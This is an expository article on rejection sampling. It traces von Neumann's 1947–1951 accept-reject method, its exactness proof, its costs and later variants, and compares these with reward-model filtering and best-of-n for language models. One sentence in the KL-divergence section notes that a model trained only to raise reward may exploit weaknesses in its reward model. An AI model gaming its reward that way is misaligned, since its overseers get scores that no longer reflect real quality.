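# Rejection sampling in statistics and as a way of filtering language model outputs by reward

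## The two procedures and the terms needed to compare them

Rejection sampling is a statistical method for drawing random samples from a probability distribution that is hard to sample directly. A program draws candidates from an easier distribution and keeps each one with a probability calculated for that candidate. The mathematician John von Neumann described the method in 1947, and physicists and statisticians still use it. Researchers who train language models later used the same name for a different procedure, in which they generate several answers to a prompt, score them with a second model, and keep the best.

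In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) matches the parts of the language-model procedure to those of the statistical one. The target distribution, which is the one we want samples from, is "high-quality completions to prompts". A prompt is the input text, and a completion is the model's whole response. The candidates come from the current language model, which takes the place of the proposal distribution, the easier one to sample from. The filter is a reward model, a model trained to give each completion a numerical score for quality. Lambert also writes that for the language-model procedure "no canonical implementation or explanation of why it works so well exists".

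Classical rejection sampling guarantees that the samples it keeps follow the target distribution exactly. This guarantee depends on the acceptance check, which is calculated from the probabilities of both the target and proposal distributions. Lambert's summary calls the check "a heuristic", which understates it. Whether a reward model can replace this calculation depends on what kinds of mathematical objects the corresponding parts of the two procedures are.

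### Sampling from a distribution

A probability distribution over a set of outcomes gives each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to one. Sampling from it means running a procedure that returns one outcome per run, so that over many runs each outcome appears in proportion to its probability.

Suppose a model can answer a prompt with only four completions, A, B, C and D. The language model that supplies the candidates is the base model (many papers call it the reference policy), and the second column gives its probability for each completion. The figures are arbitrary and simple enough to check by hand.

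| Completion | Base probability | Reward | Probability × reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.05 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.75 |

The last column sums to 0.75, the mean reward of the base model's unfiltered completions. The best completion is also the rarest, at one draw in twenty.

*Monte Carlo Techniques* (Cowan, 2025), a review for particle physicists, gives the standard way to sample from a list like this. The probabilities are laid end to end along a line from 0 to 1, so that A covers 0 to 0.50, B covers 0.50 to 0.80, C covers 0.80 to 0.95, and D covers the rest. The sampler then draws a random number from this line, with every value equally likely, and returns the completion whose stretch contains it, so 0.87 gives C.

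Suppose we want higher-reward completions to appear more often, with each completion's probability proportional to its base probability times its reward. The last column lists these weights. With only four completions, we can quickly convert the weights to probabilities by dividing each by their sum, 0.75, which gives 0 for A, 0.40 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.20 for D.

This method is infeasible for real text. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different texts of 100 tokens each. The weight of any one text is easy to find by computing its probability, running the reward model once, and multiplying. But nobody can add up the weights of all the texts, so we can't sample by laying out stretches along a line.

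Rejection sampling is designed for this situation because it works on one candidate at a time. Cowan gives two requirements for using it. We must be able to compute the target's density at any point, and we must have a distribution that is easy to sample from and that, when multiplied by some constant, is at least as large as the target everywhere.

### The base model as a distribution over completions

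A language model works well as the proposal. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines a language model as a mapping from prompts to distributions over responses.

 
Under the definition in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, then, every prompt has its own distribution, and so its own sampling problem.

The model builds a completion one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The program draws one token by the method of stretches on a line, appends it, and repeats until it draws a marker that ends the text. The probability of a whole completion y = (y₁, …, y_T) for a prompt x is the product of the steps:

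P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Suppose A opens with "No", the other three completions open with "Yes", and the base model gives each opening a probability of 0.5. If the next token after "Yes" leads to B, C or D with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, as in the table. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians that shares its main title with Lambert's book, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the same process in statistical terms, calling the prompt a covariate and the completion a draw from a conditional distribution.

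So the base model is easy to score and easy to sample, but the reward-weighted distribution is not easy to sample. In the example, A never appears under that distribution, so the first token must always be "Yes". To know this at the first step, a program would need the rewards of all the completions that could follow each possible first token, but the reward model scores only finished texts.

Strictly, the proposal distribution is the model together with its sampling settings. One of these is temperature, which sharpens the next-token probabilities when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1. Lambert gives temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0 as common when developers generate candidates for filtering. Some developers also use settings called top-k and top-p to cut off unlikely tokens at each step. A completion containing a token that was cut off has probability zero, however good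 it is.

### The reward model and what its scores mean

For a fixed prompt, a higher reward should mean a better completion. In mathematics and programming, the reward can measure correctness. Most other requests have no answer key, so developers train a reward model on human comparisons, in which an annotator reads two completions for the same prompt and picks one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of such comparisons, the question is who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. The annotator preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source.

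The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, turns such choices into scores. It assumes that each completion has a hidden score r, and that a judge prefers completion i to completion j with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))). Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the annotators' choices as probable as possible.

In the four-completion example, a judge would prefer C to B, which scores one point lower, about 73% of the time, and D to A, which scores three points lower, about 95% of the time. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

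Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, as both Lambert and Liu and colleagues point out. Adding 10 to each reward in the table preserves the ranking and every predicted comparison, but it greatly changes the distribution proportional to probability times reward, with D falling from 0.20 to about 0.06 and A rising from zero to about 0.47. This happens because the comparisons determine the order of the scores and the gaps between them, but not a zero point. The phrase "high-quality completions" is therefore not enough to define a target distribution, which needs a rule for turning scores into probabilities that does not depend on the zero point.

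The score is also an estimate of the true reward, the quality that the reward model should capture, which nobody observes directly. The slides for the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* list what goes into this one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, taste, the annotator's culture and the annotation interface. The basic Bradley-Terry set-up also treats all annotators as having the same preferences, which Liu and colleagues count among its main statistical weaknesses.

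### Measuring how far selection moves the distribution

Choosing completions by reward changes how often each one reaches the user. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new distribution P and an original distribution Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) × ln( P(y) / Q(y) ),

with the sum running over all completions y. For each completion one takes the logarithm of how many times more probable it has become, then averages these logarithms using the new probabilities. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

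If P is the reward-weighted distribution from the original table (0, 0.40, 0.40, 0.20) and Q is the base model, B contributes 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.30) = 0.12 nats to the divergence, C contributes 0.39 and D contributes 0.28. The unrounded terms add up to 0.78 nats. The mean reward is 0.75 under Q and 1.80 under P. A procedure that always returned D would reach the maximum reward of 3, with a divergence of ln(1/0.05) = 3.00 nats.

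The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If P is the base model and Q is the reward-weighted distribution, the divergence is infinite, because the base model gives half its probability to A and the reward-weighted distribution gives A none. In the usual order, where Q is the base model, the divergence is infinite only if the new distribution includes completions that the base model never produces, which cannot happen when they are picked from the base model's own candidates.

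Developers track the KL divergence because a reward model's score can differ from the true reward. Liu and colleagues explain that a model trained only to raise its reward may drift far from where it started and exploit weaknesses in the reward model, so the standard training objective subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the mean reward. The KL divergence also applies to procedures that leave the model's weights unchanged, because it compares distributions of completions regardless of how they were produced.

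### Three procedures under one name

Random acceptance, the classical procedure, draws a candidate y from the proposal distribution Q and keeps it with probability P(y) / (M × Q(y)). Otherwise, it discards the candidate and draws again. Here P is the target distribution, and M is a constant at least as large as P(y)/Q(y) for every y.

Best-of-n draws n completions from the base model, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. It runs when the user sends a prompt and does not change the base model.

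To fine-tune on filtered completions, the developer generates several completions for each of many prompts and uses the reward model to select the top ones. The developer then trains the language model further on the selected completions, which changes its weights.

Random acceptance, the fine-tuning procedure and best-of-n are all called rejection sampling somewhere in the current literature. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) uses the term for random acceptance, with inputs that include the base model as the proposal, a function that reweights completions, and a threshold M. Lambert uses it for the fine-tuning procedure and calls best-of-n a "close relative". *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for reward models, makes the same distinction. It describes rejection sampling as a way to produce training data and best-of-n as a way to use extra computation when the model is run.

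*Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, uses the name "rejection sampling" for two selection rules. Its experiment drew five candidate pieces of reasoning for each training example. "Rejection sampling" kept the first candidate with a positive score, and "best-of-N rejection sampling" kept the candidate with the highest positive score. On a measure of how well the system ranked its top ten recommendations, training on the highest-scoring candidates gave results 37.1% better than training on the first positive ones, and 27.1% better than training on a random choice among the five. Keeping the first positive candidate therefore did worse than choosing at random.

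## Von Neumann's accept-reject method and why it is exact (1947 to 1951)

The classical procedure, with its random acceptance step, came out of nuclear weapons research. In 1946, scientists at Los Alamos could estimate what a single neutron inside an exploding bomb would do next, but they could not solve the equations for the whole population of neutrons. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested using the new electronic computers to simulate a sample of neutrons one at a time, choosing the outcome of each event with random numbers. He took the idea to von Neumann, and it became known as the Monte Carlo method.

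### Random numbers for neutron paths

In March 1947 von Neumann sent Los Alamos a plan for running such a simulation on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) reconstructs the plan from archives. Each punched card held the state of one neutron. The machine would read a card and use one random number to set how far the neutron travelled before it hit a nucleus. It would use another to choose whether the neutron bounced off the nucleus, was absorbed by it, or split it and released more neutrons.

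Computers supply uniform random numbers, which are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. By contrast, Metropolis (1987) explains in his first-hand account, *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method*, that the frequency of neutron path lengths falls off exponentially with distance, so short paths are common and long ones rare. If we measure distance in average path lengths, the probability density is e^(−x), and the area under this curve between two distances is the probability that a path's length falls between them. About 37% of neutrons travel further than the average, and about 5% travel more than three times the average.

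In a letter to Ulam dated 21 May 1947, von Neumann discussed two ways of turning uniform numbers into non-uniform ones. *Stan Ulam, John von Neumann, and the Monte Carlo Method* (Eckhardt, 1987) describes both. Ulam had already proposed inversion, which is the continuous version of laying outcomes end to end along a line from 0 to 1. The computer draws a uniform number u and finds the x with a fraction u of the probability on one side. For path lengths the formula is x = −ln u, so u = 0.5 gives a path of 0.69 and u = 0.05 gives 3.00.

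Inversion requires a formula for the inverse function or a fast way to compute it. Eckhardt notes that distributions obtained from measurements often have neither. For these cases von Neumann proposed a method that only requires evaluating f(x), the height of the desired density at x. It draws two uniform numbers, x and y, and keeps x only if y is less than f(x). Each pair is a point in a rectangle around the curve, and the method keeps the points under the curve. Where the curve is twice as high, twice as many points land under it, so the kept values of x appear in the right proportions.

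### The 1951 paper

Von Neumann spoke about these methods at a symposium in Los Angeles in 1949, and George Forsythe wrote the three-page summary that appeared in 1951 as von Neumann's *Various Techniques Used in Connection With Random Digits*.

Rejection first comes up in the paper as a way to get fair tosses from a biased coin. We toss the coin twice. If the tosses match, we discard them and start again. Otherwise, we report the first one. If the tosses are independent and the coin lands heads with probability h, then heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability h(1 − h), so the reported tosses are exactly fair. We don't need to know h.

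The method wastes tosses because it discards matching pairs. Even with a fair coin, half the pairs match, and each attempt uses two tosses, so the method produces at most one result per four tosses on average. Von Neumann therefore puts its efficiency at no more than 25% of ordinary coin tossing. With h = 0.9, only 18% of the pairs differ, and a result takes about 11 tosses on average.

For continuous distributions, von Neumann starts with a density f on the interval from 0 to 1 and picks a scaling factor a that keeps a × f(x) at or below 1 everywhere. The computer draws uniform numbers X and Y from that interval, accepts X if Y ≤ a × f(X), and otherwise draws a new pair. The chance of accepting a given X is a × f(X), which is proportional to the target density f(X).

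He adds that efficiency depends on the ratio of the average value of f to its maximum. The density f(x) = 2x has an average value of 1 and a maximum of 2, so the best choice is a = 1/2 and the computer keeps half its draws. For f(x) = 10x⁹, which is concentrated near 1, the maximum is 10 and the computer keeps a tenth.

Sometimes the computer can run the test without calculating f. If a × f(x) = √(1 − x²), then Y exceeds it exactly when X² + Y² exceeds 1, so two multiplications and an addition replace the square root. The difference mattered on the machines of the time, and most of the paper's examples avoid functions that were slow to compute.

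One of these examples samples the sine of a random angle, which has density 1/(π√(1 − t²)) for t between −1 and 1. This density rises without limit at both ends, so no scaling factor can bring it below 1. Von Neumann also found it "somehow silly" to draw an angle and compute its sine by feeding a random number into a power series. Instead, the computer draws X and Y and rejects the pair if X² + Y² > 1. The remaining points fill a quarter circle evenly, so every direction from the corner is equally likely, and X/√(X² + Y²) with a random sign has the required distribution. The quarter circle covers π/4 of the unit square, so the computer keeps about 79% of the pairs. By a trigonometric identity, (X² − Y²)/(X² + Y²) has the same distribution and needs no square root.

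In the last example, von Neumann returns to neutron path lengths and replaces the logarithm with a procedure he compares to blackjack. The computer draws uniform numbers Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ and so on for as long as each is smaller than the one before. Let n be the length of this decreasing run. If n is odd, the computer accepts Y₁ as the path length; otherwise it rejects the whole run.

To see why this works, suppose Y₁ = x. The probability that the run has an odd length is

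1 − x + x²/2! − x³/3! + … = e^(−x),

which is the height of the density at x. The computer therefore accepts x with exactly the right probability without ever calculating e^(−x). This covers paths between 0 and 1. For longer ones, the computer adds 1 to the eventual result each time it rejects a run.

Von Neumann estimated that each path length would take about six random numbers. That looks too high, because a run uses e ≈ 2.72 numbers on average and succeeds with probability 1 − 1/e, so each path length takes an average of e/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 4.3. He conceded that approximating the logarithm with a power series was slightly quicker on ENIAC.

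### The general algorithm

The draws in the 1951 paper all start from uniform numbers, which wastes many of them when the target has a tall peak. The general method allows any proposal distribution. Devroye (2010), in *Complexity Questions in Non-Uniform Random Variate Generation*, credits this version to von Neumann too, although von Neumann never writes it out in the 1951 paper.

Write p for the target, q for the proposal and M for the bound, so that p(x) ≤ M × q(x) at every x. Random acceptance then runs as follows:

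1. Draw x from q.
2. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
3. If u ≤ p(x) / (M × q(x)), return x. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

Because of the bound, the fraction in step 3 never exceeds 1, so it is a valid probability. If q is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, then q(x) is 1 throughout the interval and M is 1/a, which gives the 1951 method.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a colliding neutron should scatter with probability 0.6, be captured by the nucleus with probability 0.3, and cause fission with probability 0.1. Our proposal picks each outcome with probability 1/3. The largest ratio of target to proposal is 0.6/(1/3) = 1.8, so we set M = 1.8. We then make 1,800 draws.

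| Outcome | Target p | Proposal q | p/q | Chance of acceptance | Drawn | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1.8 | 1 | 600 | 600 |
| Absorption | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.9 | 1/2 | 600 | 300 |
| Fission | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.3 | 1/6 | 600 | 100 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1 | | | 1,800 | 1,000 |

The counts are expected averages over many runs. The kept draws have the target proportions, 600 to 300 to 100. The program keeps every scattering draw because the proposal underproduces scattering the most, and it rejects some draws of the other two types to match the target proportions.

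### Why the accepted draws follow the target

The proof takes a few lines. In one pass through the steps, the program draws a particular x with probability q(x) and then keeps it with probability p(x)/(M × q(x)). The probability that both happen is

q(x) × p(x) / (M × q(x)) = p(x) / M.

The proposal has cancelled out. Adding p(x)/M over every x gives the probability that the program keeps anything at all on this pass. Since the target probabilities sum to 1, this acceptance rate is 1/M. Dividing one by the other gives the probability that a kept draw is x:

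(p(x) / M) / (1 / M) = p(x).

For continuous distributions, densities replace the probabilities and integrals replace the sums.

The program repeats until it accepts something. To return x on pass number k, it must fail k − 1 times and then succeed with x, which has probability

(1 − 1/M)^(k−1) × p(x) / M.

The number of draws therefore follows a geometric distribution with mean M, like the number of die rolls it takes to get a six. The formula factors into one part that contains only k and another that contains only x, so a sample that took a hundred attempts has the same distribution as one accepted on the first.

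Rejection sampling is exact in the sense that even a single accepted draw is a perfect sample from p, and M affects only how long it takes to get one. The proof assumes perfect uniform numbers and perfect arithmetic, and Kuhl (2017), in *History of Random Variate Generation*, points out that real computers provide neither. The resulting errors come from the computer, not from the accept-reject method. Von Neumann was well aware of these limitations, and his 1951 paper is best known for his remark that anyone who makes random digits by arithmetic is "in a state of sin".

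### What a sample costs

M is at least 1 because p and q both sum to 1, and it equals 1 only if p and q are the same distribution. The best M for a given proposal is the largest value of p(x)/q(x). A larger M also works but rejects more draws. In the collision example, M = 3 would cut the acceptance rate from 56% to 33% and leave the proportions unchanged.

The waiting time also varies a lot. Its standard deviation is √(M² − M), which is almost as large as the mean when M is large. With M = 100, half of all accepted samples take 69 draws or fewer, but about one in twenty takes more than 300.

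Kuhl divides the running time into the time to draw a candidate, the time to test it and the number of repetitions. A better proposal can greatly reduce the repetitions. Devroye (2006), in *Nonuniform Random Variate Generation*, gives the example of a density f on the interval from 0 to 1 that starts at height H and never rises. A uniform proposal needs H draws per sample on average. But because f never rises, the area under it up to any point x is at least x × f(x). That area can't exceed 1, so f(x) is at most 1/x. If we draw candidates in proportion to the smaller of H and 1/x, each sample needs only 1 + ln H draws on average. For H = 1,000, this is about 8 draws instead of 1,000.

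Devroye also shows how to sample from the normal distribution, the bell curve, using the Laplace distribution as the proposal. The Laplace density is e^(−|x|)/2, with a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the bell curve. The ratio of the two densities is largest at x = 1 and x = −1, where it equals √(2e/π), or about 1.32 (the paper prints 1.35). So the program keeps about 76% of its candidates, and the chance of accepting x simplifies to

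exp(−(|x| − 1)² / 2).

It keeps a candidate at 1 every time, one at 0 about 61% of the time, and one at 3 about 14% of the time.

### Why the normalising constant can stay unknown

The normal density contains the factor 1/√(2π), which makes the area under the curve equal 1. This factor is missing from the acceptance formula above because it appears in both p(x) and M and so cancels.

The same happens with any target. Suppose we know only a weight w(x) for each outcome. The target is p(x) = w(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of all the weights, which we cannot calculate. We choose M so that w(x) ≤ M × q(x) everywhere, draw x from q, and accept it with probability w(x)/(M × q(x)). The probability of drawing and keeping x is w(x)/M, and the acceptance rate is Z/M. Dividing the first by the second gives w(x)/Z, so the accepted draws follow p even though the program never uses Z.

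For the collisions, we could use the weights 6, 3 and 1. Dividing them by the proposal probabilities gives 18, 9 and 3, so M is 18 and the acceptance probabilities are still 1, 1/2 and 1/6. We can recover Z, the sum of the weights, afterwards by multiplying M by the share of draws kept, since 18 × 0.556 is 10.

For texts, this avoids summing the weights of all possible completions. The program still needs a valid M, which can be just as hard to find as that sum.

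### The three requirements

The proof depends on three conditions, which spell out Cowan's two requirements more fully:

1. The proposal must be able to produce everything that the target allows. Wherever p(x) is above zero, q(x) must be too.
2. The ratio p(x)/q(x) must have an upper limit, and we must know a number M at or above it. (Statisticians later found ways to manage without a known M.)
3. We must be able to calculate the target at any candidate x, at least up to a constant factor. The same goes for the proposal, since q(x) is also in the test.

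If the proposal never draws an outcome that the target includes, the program still runs without reporting an error. Suppose our proposal picks scattering or absorption with probability 1/2 each and never picks fission. The largest ratio of target to proposal probability among these two outcomes is 1.2, so we set M = 1.2. The program then returns scattering two-thirds of the time and absorption one-third. The ratio of scattering to absorption is correct, but fission never occurs, however many draws we make.

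A proposal can also cover everything and still have no finite M. As the online textbook section *Rejection Sampling* explains, the ratio of the target's density to the proposal's grows without limit if the proposal's density falls towards zero faster. This happens if we swap the roles in Devroye's example, making the Laplace distribution the target and the normal distribution the proposal. At x = 5 the target's density is already about 2,300 times the proposal's, and the ratio keeps growing further out. So a proposal should be more spread out than its target.

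### What happens when M is too low

If M is below the largest value of p(x)/q(x), the acceptance probability p(x)/(M × q(x)) exceeds 1 for some x. A program can't accept a candidate with a probability above 1, so it always accepts those x. The probability of drawing and keeping x is the smaller of q(x) and p(x)/M, so the accepted draws follow a clipped version of the target, proportional to the smaller of p(x) and M × q(x).

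The collision example shows how the output changes as M falls:

| M | Scattering | Absorption | Fission | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 33% |
| 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 56% |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 78% |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 100% |

The first two rows are exact because M is at least 1.8. At 1.2 the program clips scattering's acceptance probability, so scattering's share drops from 0.60 to 0.50, while absorption remains three times as common as fission. At 0.3 the program accepts every draw, so its output follows the proposal distribution. When M is too low, the output distribution therefore lies between the target and the proposal, and the outcomes the proposal most underproduces become too rare.

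The acceptance rate rises as the samples get worse, so a programmer who watches only speed will think the program has improved. When the target is normalised, comparing the acceptance rate with 1/M reveals the error. At M = 1.2, the rate should be 83% but is 67%. The rate also falls below 1/M when the proposal never samples part of the target's range. But this check needs the normalising constant, which is unknown in the cases where rejection sampling is most useful.

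A program can also flag any candidate whose ratio exceeds M. This works only for candidates that it draws, and the largest ratios often belong to outcomes that the proposal rarely produces. Suppose the target gives an outcome a probability of 1 in 10 and the proposal gives it 1 in 1,000, a ratio of 100. A trial run of 500 draws has a 61% chance of missing that outcome. If all the other outcomes have ratios of about 0.9 and we set M from those, the program will accept every candidate, and the missed outcome will make up a thousandth of the samples instead of a tenth.

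## Sampling when the bound is unknown or the cost is too high (from 1953)

Rejection sampling is efficient for a single number with a bound of M = 1.2, since the program keeps five out of six candidates on average. If the target consists of d independent numbers, each with a bound of 1.2, their densities multiply. The ratio of target to proposal for the whole set is then a product of d ratios, and its largest value is 1.2^d, which is also the average number of draws per kept sample.

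| Numbers in each sample (d) | Average draws per kept sample |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 9,100 |
| 100 | 83 million |
| 200 | 7 × 10^15 |

If the numbers are independent, we can sample each one separately, and a hundred of them take only 120 draws. We can't do this when we can only test the complete set, as with a reward model that scores only finished texts. In that case, one bad number means we have to discard the other ninety-nine too.

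In *An Easy Rejection Sampling Baseline via Gradient Refined Proposals*, Raff, McLean and Holt (2023) describe rejection sampling as a common tool for problems with at most two dimensions. They also dispute its reputation as easy, because devising a good proposal and finding M often take a lot of mathematical work.

### Building the bound from tangents

Gibbs sampling breaks a many-dimensional problem into one-dimensional ones. It redraws each parameter of a statistical model in turn from its distribution given the current values of all the others. It usually needs only one draw from each of many thousands of different densities, so finding M by optimisation would take thousands of searches, each for a single draw. Gilks and Wild (1992), in *Adaptive Rejection Sampling for Gibbs Sampling*, avoid these searches by building the bound as they sample.

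Their method requires a log-concave density, which means that the slope of the logarithm of the density never increases from left to right. Normal, exponential and logistic densities qualify, but a density with two separate peaks does not. Any tangent to a log-concave density's logarithm lies on or above the whole graph, so a few tangents give a valid upper bound. The method runs as follows:

1. Pick two starting points, one on each side of the peak, and compute the log density and its slope at both.
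2. Draw the tangents at these points. Together they form a roof over the log density. Taking exponentials turns the roof into pieces of exponential curves, which are easy to sample.
3. Join neighbouring points with straight lines. These lie on or below the log density, so their exponentials give a lower curve.
4. Draw a candidate x from the distribution under the upper curve, and a uniform number u. If u is at most the ratio of the lower curve to the upper curve at x, accept x immediately. The density is at least as high as the lower curve, so x would have passed the full test anyway.
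5. Otherwise, compute the density at x. Accept x if u is at most the ratio of the density to the upper curve, and reject it if not.
6. After any computation in step 5, add x to the list of points and redraw both curves.

For example, suppose the target is the normal distribution and the starting points are −1 and 1. Leaving out the constant, the log density is −x²/2, and its tangents are 0.5 + x and 0.5 − x. Their exponentials form the Laplace curve from Devroye's example, so the acceptance rate starts at 76%. Suppose the first candidate is x = 0, where the lower curve is 37% as high as the upper one and the density is 61% as high. If u is 0.2, the program accepts without computing the density. If u is 0.5, it computes the density and accepts, and if u is 0.8, it computes the density and rejects. Whenever it computes the density, even if it accepts the candidate, it adds the tangent at 0,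 which lowers the upper curve there and raises the acceptance rate to 84%.

The upper curve is a valid bound at every stage, so the proof for ordinary rejection sampling applies to each candidate, whatever happened before. The accepted draws are therefore independent and follow the target distribution exactly.

Gilks and Wild counted how often the program computed the density. From starting points of −1 and 1, one normal draw took 2.8 evaluations on average, including the two at the start. Moving the starting points out to −10 and 10 raised this only to 5.1. A hundred draws took about 15 evaluations in total, and a thousand took about 30. They also used the method to analyse how 13 antibodies reacted with 15 types of human cell. Each draw there took three evaluations on average, and one evaluation could mean multiplying more than 150 terms.

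Adaptive rejection sampling works without a known M and loses no accuracy, but it applies only to one-dimensional, log-concave densities.

Lambert cites this paper for the origin of the name "rejection sampling" in language-model training. The name was already standard by 1992, and Gilks and Wild explain the ordinary method before introducing their own.

### Using the largest ratio so far

If the density isn't log-concave, a program can estimate M from its own candidates. *Empirical supremum rejection sampling* (Caffo, Booth and Davison, 2002) replaces M in the ordinary accept-reject test with the largest ratio p(x)/q(x) found so far. When a candidate has a larger ratio, that ratio becomes the estimate for later candidates.

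In the collision example, scattering has the largest ratio, 1.8, and the proposal picks it a third of the time. The estimate therefore reaches 1.8 after three candidates on average. From then on, the program accepts and rejects the same candidates as one that had the right M from the start.

Caffo and colleagues prove that this happens in general when the outcomes are discrete. If both versions use the same candidates and the same uniform numbers, their outputs differ only a finite number of times. That number can still be large. For example, the outcome from the previous section has probability 1 in 10 under the target and 1 in 1,000 under the proposal. The two versions can disagree on the i-th sample only if the program has not yet drawn this outcome. The probability of that is at most 0.999^(i−1), a bound of 37% for the thousandth sample and 1% for roughly the 4,600th. The program does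 not correct the samples it has already returned.

With continuous distributions, the estimate may never reach M exactly. Caffo and colleagues show that averages over the samples still converge to the right values, and that the usual formulas for their statistical error still apply in the long run. Both results require that the proposal cover the target, that M be finite, and that the ratio equal M at some point.

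They tested the method on a model for 10 successes in 30 trials, with two proposals. A normal distribution chosen without using the data had an acceptance rate of only 2%. A heavier-tailed distribution fitted to the target had a rate above 85%, but its M had no closed formula. Among the first 10 candidates, the program wrongly accepted 33% with the poor proposal and 3% with the good one. Among the first 100, the figures were 7% and less than 1%. With this method, we can choose a proposal that fits the target well even if its M is hard to calculate.

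The method does not require M to be known, though a finite M must still exist. Its early samples are only approximate, and they are dependent because each decision to accept or reject depends on earlier candidates. Caffo and colleagues therefore advise against it when we need only one draw from each distribution, as in Gibbs sampling. A language model that gives one answer to each prompt would have the same problem, because each prompt has its own M, which would have to be estimated from scratch.

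### Moving from the current state

Metropolis sampling needs no bound M, and it works in hundreds of dimensions. Metropolis, Rosenbluth and colleagues introduced it in *Equation of State Calculations by Fast Computing Machines* (1953) to calculate the pressure of a substance from the positions of its molecules. An arrangement with energy E has a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Placing the molecules at random and weighting each arrangement by this factor wastes most of the computation when the molecules are tightly packed, because nearly every random arrangement has a tiny weight.

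Their program instead starts from any arrangement and moves one molecule a small random distance. It keeps the move if the energy falls. If the energy rises by ΔE, it keeps the move with probability exp(−ΔE/kT) and otherwise puts the molecule back. It then counts the current arrangement, even if it rejected the move, and tries the next molecule.

In the modern notation of Jorgensen's *Perspective on "Equation of state calculations by fast computing machines"*, the program moves from state i to state j with probability min(1, p_j/p_i). This probability depends only on the ratio of two target probabilities, so the normalising constant cancels.

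The program must count the old state again after a rejection. In the collision example, suppose it proposes one of the other two outcomes at each step, with equal chances. From scattering (0.6), it accepts a move to absorption (0.3) half the time and a move to fission (0.1) a sixth of the time. It accepts every move from fission. Over 1,200 steps with the right proportions, the program is at scattering 720 times, proposes fission on 360 of these and moves there on 60. It is at fission 120 times, proposes scattering on 60 of these and always moves there. Moves in the two directions balance, as they do for the other pairs, so the proportions stay at 60%, 30% and 10%. If the program recorded a state only after a successful move, it would report 40%, 40% and 20%.

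Metropolis and colleagues applied the method to 224 hard discs in a square, or 448 coordinates. Discs cannot overlap, so the test became pass-or-fail, and the program undid any move that caused an overlap. They chose a step size at which it undid about half the moves, because much larger steps would nearly always fail and much smaller ones would barely change the arrangement. Each point on their pressure curve took four to five hours of computing, and the average error was about 3%.

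Metropolis sampling does not need the bound M, and its proposal only has to be able to reach every state eventually. We still need to calculate the target up to a constant factor. The draws are no longer independent or exact, because each state depends on the one before and the distribution approaches the target only gradually. The 1953 proof does not establish how long this takes.

Gilks, Best and Tan (1995), in *Adaptive Rejection Metropolis Sampling Within Gibbs Sampling*, added a Metropolis step to the tangent method so that it could handle densities that aren't log-concave. The drawback is that successive draws depend on each other.

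### Drawing from a finite pool

Smith and Gelfand (1991), in *Bayes Theorem from a Sampling-Resampling Perspective*, suggest another method for when M is not readily available. We draw a pool of n candidates from the proposal and give each one the weight p(x)/q(x). Then we pick one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Donald Rubin had earlier called this sampling/importance resampling, in a comment on Tanner and Wong's *The Calculation of Posterior Distributions by Data Augmentation* (1987).

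The result depends on the size of the pool. For the collisions, where the weights are in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, one pick from a fresh pool has these probabilities:

| Pool size | Scattering | Absorption | Fission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Unlimited | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

If the pool contains only one draw, that draw is always selected, so the output follows the proposal distribution. Larger pools bring the output closer to the target distribution, and Smith and Gelfand warn that the pool must be larger the less the proposal and target resemble each other. A rare outcome that is missing from the pool can't be selected, whatever the weights.

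Rejection sampling compares each candidate with a fixed bound, M, and we can't know in advance how many candidates it will need. Importance resampling compares the candidates in a pool with one another, so it doesn't need M, and we know beforehand how much computation it will take. However, its samples are only approximate for any finite pool, and repeated picks from the same pool may return the same candidate. Best-of-n also compares candidates in a finite pool, but it always picks the one with the highest score.

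### Keeping the parameters whose simulations match the data

All these methods need to calculate the target, at least up to a constant factor. Approximate Bayesian computation, or ABC, does not.

In Bayesian statistics, the prior distribution describes what we believe about an unknown parameter before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data for a given value of the parameter. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior distribution, which describes what we should believe after seeing the data. Smith and Gelfand point out that rejection sampling is a simple way to turn samples from the prior into samples from the posterior. We draw values from the prior and keep each with a probability equal to its likelihood divided by the largest possible likelihood.

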